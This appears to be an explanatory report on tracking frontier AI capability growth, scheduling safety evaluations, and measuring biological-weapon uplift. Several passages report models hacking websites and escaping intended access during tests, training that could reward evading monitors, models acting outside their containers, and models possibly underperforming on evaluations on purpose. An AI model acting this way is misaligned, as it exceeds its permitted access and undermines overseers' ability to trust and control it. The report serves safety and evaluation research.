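*P* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *k* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When *k* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted results match the real ones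 as closely as possible. Two models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as enough other models took more than one of the tests to link them.

Epoch's capability scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A 20-point difference is therefore the gap between those two models, and a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one scoring 130. Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

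An overall score can also hide large differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index score of GPT-6 Astra, which led at the time with 166. The model scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. A developer worried about cyberattacks would care more about the software engineering score, and neither score is much help in assessing biological weapons risk.

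Scores are also uncertain, especially for old models that took few of the tests. In the data Epoch used for a study of progress up to December 2025, the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 ran from about 115 to 133. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

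### Reading a bend in the trend

If the index rises along a straight line, a developer can extend the line to estimate its next model's score, but the estimate will be off if the slope changes. To look for such a change, Epoch AI took the 17 models that each set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted two straight lines that met at that date, and it chose the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

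Extending the earlier line for two years would have given a forecast about 14 points too low, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. But the date and size of the bend are much less certain than they look. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, the date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024 and the speedup from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The two-line model still outperformed a single line in 80% to 90% of the repetitions, so some acceleration probably did occur.

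In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

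The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and gives the model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, although there was also little early data for comparison. The three measures that accelerated are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way, and much of biology is probably in that category.

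### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

An estimate of how much capability growth has sped up can depend heavily on where the trend is assumed to break, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal tests and is not directly comparable with Epoch's. AECI scores had followed a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic then estimated the speedup twice, placing the break at a different earlier model each time.

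| Where the break is placed | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The second estimate is so large because it spreads the jump over only two months. Neither estimate could show whether progress had become permanently faster or had jumped once. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, suggested a single jump. It scored only 1.0 point above the older trend of 13.6 points a year, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The jump may have occurred because Mythos was a new and larger class of model. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon afterward that any help from Mythos in developing it would barely have had time to show.

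By the autumn there were more models to compare. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the trend with unusual access to the company, including unreleased models. The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that METR's evidence counts against a jump with no later change in speed. But dprkay redrew METR's chart using different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. The figure rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model. Both figures are below 2, and one of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether progress has doubled in speed.

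dprkay's own guess was that the speedup had been around 1.5 times for much of 2026 and had recently reached about two. The error bars were wide enough that the pattern might also be noise. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with access to it, METR and Anthropic researchers remained quite uncertain about how to put it together.

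Another explanation is delayed scaling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separated the index trend by company. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar amount, roughly a doubling, in late 2025. So each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and the industry as a whole has not become four times as fast.

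On this view, Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, and its coding agents may have contributed little. This is a serious alternative to the idea that AI has begun to speed up its own development, since nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 bend. A one-time catch-up should leave Anthropic on a new straight line, whereas the line should keep bending if models increasingly improve their successors.

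### The published loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no information about pretraining loss at the leading companies. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The test text came from OpenAI's own code, as it had for GPT-4. Pachocki argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared metric, which he hoped would also help them agree on limits to the pace of development.

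GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss is an average of logarithms, and these seemingly small differences correspond to a rise in the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token, from about 37% to 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but loss alone does not indicate what those would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

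*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time and puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The estimate rests on only 13 models, most of them from before the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

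Part of this could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about the shape of the graph, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were, which could make the earlier part of the curve too flat. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokens had changed again.

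Critics also objected to the use of code, since recent models train on more of it and might have improved at code in particular. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by measuring the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This makes the code explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models might differ from the open ones.

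Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve, written up by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The two companies measured loss on different data, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Some of the difference is because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

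### Why loss and index scores disagree

The two measures give very different accounts of the same models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, lists these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their index scores differed by 22 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

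Most of this mismatch arises because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of that training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. A developer that tracked only its loss over that period would have missed nearly all the progress.

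Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress does not show up as lower loss. Across the 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) happened without any change in loss. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applied to the leading closed models. The result also comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training, and they might behave differently if they could improve only one.

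In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a bend at the same time. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers offered on December 5. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. An index allows a model to use many tokens, so the model's score can rise when either ability improves. On this account, OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its recent ones more from better prediction, so the index could stay on a fairly steady line while the loss curve bent.

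This fits the pattern of o1 and o3, but it is still a hypothesis. METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. If it is right, a steady index offers little reassurance, because the two sources of progress could speed up together in a future model. A developer can calculate loss during and immediately after pretraining, but much of what it needs to know about dangerous skills depends on later post-training.

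## When models are tested during development

Loss and index scores show that a model is improving, but developers need tests of specific skills to find out how close it is to a capability threshold. The most thorough tests take weeks or months, and training often continues in the meantime. Developers therefore need rules for when to test.

### From training to release

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so developers rely on forecasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, called for an informal estimate, at the end of each full round of testing, of how much the model's results would improve by the next round with more training and better elicitation.

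During pretraining, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, which they can test. Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic compared an unfinished model with any earlier model that needed the tighter ASL-3 security. If the unfinished model was already as capable and the security was not ready, the company had to pause training.

Testers can easily underestimate a checkpoint's abilities. A model fresh from pretraining is poor at following instructions and using tools, so it may fail a task even if it has the necessary knowledge. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic planned to give checkpoints some extra training (fine-tuning) before testing them. It also warned that partway through a training run, performance might not rise in step with the computation used.

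After reinforcement learning, the model is close to the one people will use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that scored well above the company's earlier trend, describes tests on several snapshots of the model. For catastrophic risks, testers also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model could do. The company based its conclusions on both the release candidates' results and the trend during training.

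Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Before most staff could use it, Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but gave only a few partners access, because tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

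Testing also has to continue after release, since people can get more out of the same weights as prompts, tools and scaffolding improve. Significant changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or download its weights, can also make an earlier assessment unreliable. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when that happens.

### What sets off a round of tests

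The early policies tied testing mainly to effective compute. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's first policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for a sixfold one. None of the companies showed that its number was the right one.

Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's results, such as its loss on a test set. If better methods let a model reach a loss that would have taken four times as much computation with the old methods, effective compute would rise fourfold, even if the developer used no more chips.

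Anthropic also tested every three months to catch later gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind planned to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Developers can also use a simple test to decide whether to run a more extensive one. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, testers might start with multiple-choice questions and go further only if the model did well. By 2025, Anthropic had made this a formal preliminary assessment. A model that was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model needed no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order them.

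Google DeepMind uses the alerts from its quick tests mainly for timing, and may test more often or move the alerts if models improve too fast for its safety buffer. OpenAI uses its quick automated tests mainly to decide whether to do a deep dive.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also replaced the twofold trigger with a list of deployments that need an assessment. The list includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and internal-use agents if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. This avoids having to measure effective compute, but someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial advance.

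### How much time a safety buffer buys

With testing at fixed intervals, a model could score just below the alert threshold in one round and have four times as much effective compute by the next. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests would raise an alert while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. Training could then continue during the tests.

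The time this gives a developer depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows *g*-fold a year, a *k*-fold increase takes *t* months:

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Bengio and colleagues estimated growth of ten- to thirtyfold a year. At thirtyfold, a fourfold increase takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 30, or about 4.9 months. The last row of the table shows what would happen if progress then doubled in speed, so that two years of thirtyfold growth fit into one.

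| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold increase | Sixfold increase | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | About 9 weeks |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | About 6 weeks |
| 900-fold | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | About 3 weeks |

The last column shows the time left for testing in the worst case, where the model only just missed the alert in the previous round. Anthropic's 2025 rules said full testing should ideally finish within about a month of the trigger. At thirtyfold growth, effective compute rises by about a third in a month, so by the end of testing the model would have about 5.3 times the effective compute it had in the previous round, still inside the sixfold buffer. At the doubled speed it would have about seven times as much, and could pass the threshold before testing finished.

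The developer could make up for this by testing after every threefold increase instead. But at the doubled speed, a new round would start about every two months, and testing would take half of that time. A larger buffer would avoid the rush but would cause more false alarms and possibly unnecessary pauses.

All of this assumes that a developer can build tests that provide a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic found it couldn't do reliably. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that buffer and had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

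Progress from reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for this method. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic measured effective compute on pretrained models, using data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It had no metric for the effect of improvements made after pretraining, so it counted them in calendar time. A trigger based only on loss would probably have missed the progress from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, which barely showed up in pretraining loss.

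In such a case, the calendar is the only automatic trigger left, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast the model is improving. If progress is equivalent to thirtyfold growth per year, six months brings about a 5.5-fold increase, which is barely inside the old buffer. At the doubled speed, six months would bring a thirtyfold increase.

### From fixed intervals to Risk Reports

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between rounds of testing from three months to six for practical reasons. It had finished its latest round three days late, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. According to the policy's change log, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over comprehensive testing and better methods. More frequent testing isn't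 automatically safer, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous skill, but the longer interval also gave models more time to change between rounds.

The 2025 rules kept the fourfold trigger and let the Responsible Scaling Officer tighten it. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

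Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this schedule in February 2026. The company published its first Risk Report that month and now publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and some internal ones, and explains the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when the company publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, after which it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The July 2026 version of the policy limits the second case to misalignment and automated research, whereas the February version referred to risks from any of the company's capability thresholds.

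These rules cover publishing an analysis and set no fixed interval for the underlying tests. "Significantly more capable" is also a judgment, whereas the earlier threshold of a fourfold increase was at least meant to be a measurement. But the new rules cover models that Anthropic never plans to release, and the judgment can take reinforcement learning into account. The 30-day limit is the weakest part, because the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about a model, which may be some time after staff start using it.

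A Risk Report can also be somewhat out of date when it appears. Since July, Anthropic has allowed its reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. The August report used the full 30 days, describing the situation on July 15 and appearing on August 14. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

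### Models in use before release

If a developer tests a model only just before release, its staff may already have used the model for weeks or months, often giving it access to valuable code and computers. During that time, a misaligned model could sabotage research, a thief could steal the weights, and the model could speed up work on its successor, all before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

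Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The 24-hour review was clearly better than no review, but a day is too short for a human uplift trial or most expert red-teaming. The review could show little beyond whether the model behaved badly in the situations the reviewers tried. Anthropic later acknowledged that, late in its evaluation, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

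Some models are never released. The August Risk Report covers "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic may have considered it too dangerous to release. In either case, a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

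OpenAI has published less about how long its staff use models before release, but its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra block internal use until the model passes alignment tests.

Even a check before internal use can come too late, because models already act on computers during reinforcement learning and the tests themselves. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a large review at Anthropic, which found a similar problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company hadn't noticed.

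According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company responded by pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practice tasks) for several weeks on unreleased models. It resumed most of the work after adding an automated monitor, which it adjusted so that training would not reward models for evading it. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

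Outsiders still can't tell how often models deployed internally misbehave. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered when he asked how many times in the past year such a model had acted outside its authorized container, the isolated environment meant to confine it.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have all introduced rules for frontier developers, and GovAI points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for them. None of the three sets a single testing interval for all developers.

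The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering a model's whole life. Companies that sign its safety chapter must choose when to run lighter tests, such as automated ones. They can set these points by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and generally update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026.

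Under the code, a company could make the start of internal use one of its trigger points, but the deadline for the full assessment depends on when the model goes on the market. The company could therefore still use a model internally before fully assessing it, much as it could with testing before release, although lighter tests partly fill this gap.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from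 internal use. The public gets a summary of the risk assessment only when a new or substantially modified model is deployed.

The law does not specify which tests a developer must run before staff start using a model, or how long testing should last. A one-day review could therefore satisfy the law if it matched the developer's published framework.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so large developers should face similar timing requirements in both states.

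## Testing for help with biological weapons

In biology, quick and slow tests have so far given very different results. The best models easily beat virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than novices with only the internet.

### Written questions

The simplest question sets cover knowledge found in textbooks and research papers. A high score on them is weak evidence of uplift, because a person with a search engine could find many of the same answers.

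Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the likely cause or a remedy. The answers are harder to look up because published instructions rarely cover everything that can go wrong, so beginners usually depend on an experienced colleague. Developers worry about models that can take the colleague's place because they remove one of the bottlenecks in developing a weapon.

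The best-known set of such questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues released in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures skills that ordinary virologists use and that a weapon maker might also need. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties, even though they could search the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In explaining why a laboratory trial seemed necessary, METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

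The scoring rule makes the experts look worse than they are. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and no others. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, their chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. At 91% per statement, it is 0.91⁵, or about 62%. So an expert who scores 22% may still know a great deal. The models' lead is large even in this simplified example, since at 91% they would misjudge about a third as many statements as the experts.

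The best models have now reached roughly that higher score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest flagship before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model at about 61%, three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the result. It did modestly better than earlier models on a related test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. Its scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

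Evaluations differ on whether models are better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concluded in 2025 that models had surpassed PhD-level experts. But OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of questions and experts, so any claim that models outperform experts should name the test.

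In all of these tests, an expert has also already done part of the work by noticing the problem, picking out the relevant details and describing them in technical language. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask next or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. A written test also can't measure a person's manual skill.

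### Novices and experts at a computer

Researchers have to test people to find out what they do with a model's knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and agent tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline.

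But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some participants must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers, so a model's own score can overstate how much it will help a beginner. The format also favors AI because a novice can copy an answer from a screen, which isn't possible with a successful experiment.

Planning trials give participants a longer task: writing a plan for a biological scenario, with or without a model. Experts then grade the plans. These trials measure whether AI helps people choose and organize information over many steps. They do not test whether anyone could obtain the materials or carry out the plan.

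The first two large studies of whether AI models help people with biological weapons appeared in January 2024. RAND compared people who had only the internet with people who also had one of two publicly available models. OpenAI gave participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has since run planning trials for several Claude models.

| Trial | Participants | Result, compared with the internet alone |
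|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | One model slightly lowered the scores and the other slightly raised them; neither difference was statistically significant |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Small groups | 63% of the marks against 25%, or about 2.5 times as many, with a margin of about 13 points on each score |
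| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Experts with PhDs | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 33 biologists with PhDs | 64% of the marks against 37%, or about 1.7 times as many; statistically significant |

The 2024 studies were weak evidence that the models gave no help, though they were often taken as reassuring. RAND's participants ran into refusals, and in OpenAI's study both groups improved slightly in accuracy and completeness. The studies showed only that any benefit from those models was too small or too variable for trials of that size to detect.

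The ratios in Anthropic's trials fall from 2.5 to 1.7, more likely because the tasks and participants changed than because newer models help less. Biologists with PhDs can do a good deal without AI, which leaves less room for a high ratio.

A planning score also doesn't measure the chance of success, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of one mistake. In the Mythos Preview trial, the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used a stricter outcome, whether the written protocol was feasible. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as those with the internet alone. That result is much more worrying than a rise in marks, though it doesn't show whether non-experts could carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

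### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trials published before 2026 were very small. In one, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten novices attempt a harmless procedure. Those who could use AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues at the research organization Active Site ran a far larger trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual biological filters.

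The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no protocols or technical guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance so they couldn't choose a more favorable one afterward.

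Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been higher than the internet group's.

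The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial like this would have detected a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about three-quarters of the time.

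The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but looking only at people who stayed weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

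When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model to combine the evidence, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. But they chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result. It is reasonable evidence of modest help from the models of mid-2025 and fairly good evidence against a very large effect on novices under these conditions.

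The test was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory, and the researchers had separated and simplified the tasks. But participants worked alone for limited hours and could not study between sessions, while a determined group could work together for much longer.

Many participants also used the models poorly, or at least narrowly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to them. But participants who used AI more were not noticeably better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

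### How to calculate uplift

The cell-growing task also shows how much the choice of calculation matters. In the AI group 53 of 77 people succeeded, and in the internet group 42 of 76. Researchers can divide one success rate by the other or subtract them:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_{AI}}{p_{control}} = \frac{0.688}{0.553} \approx 1.25$$

$$\text{difference} = p_{AI} - p_{control} = 0.688 - 0.553 \approx 0.135$$

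Here *p* is the share of a group that succeeded. The same results from 153 people can give different impressions depending on the measure. AI users were about 1.25 times as likely to succeed, which sounds modest. Their success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, or about 13 or 14 extra successes for every 100 people who try, which sounds like a lot. Their failure rate was about 30% lower, at 31.2% compared with 44.7%.

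The ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. More than half of the internet group succeeded at this task, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. A test that most novices can pass without AI can't show a fivefold uplift, however good the model is.

The opposite happens when success is rare. If AI raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the ratio would be 5 but the difference only 0.4 percentage points. That increase could still matter enormously if each success might kill thousands of people. The ratio is how many times as many successes to expect from the same number of attempts, and the difference is how many extra successes to expect per attempt. To judge the danger, a developer needs the baseline success rate, either the ratio or the difference, and some idea of how many people would try.

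An uplift ratio from a laboratory task does not translate directly into an equal increase in the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgment, not a measurement, but it makes sense because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent outbreaks, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices using AI.

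### The developers' latest results

Test questions about helping novices with known weapons no longer distinguish well between the leading models, and developers now put much of their effort into testing for the higher thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for its High and Critical levels. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model's results were slightly worse than before on the High-level tests and slightly better overall on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but is not confident, partly because a model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform.

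Some newer tests measure research ability instead of textbook knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which keeps the answers out of the training data but leaves a very small sample. Another test grades new methods in computational biology for accuracy and novelty.

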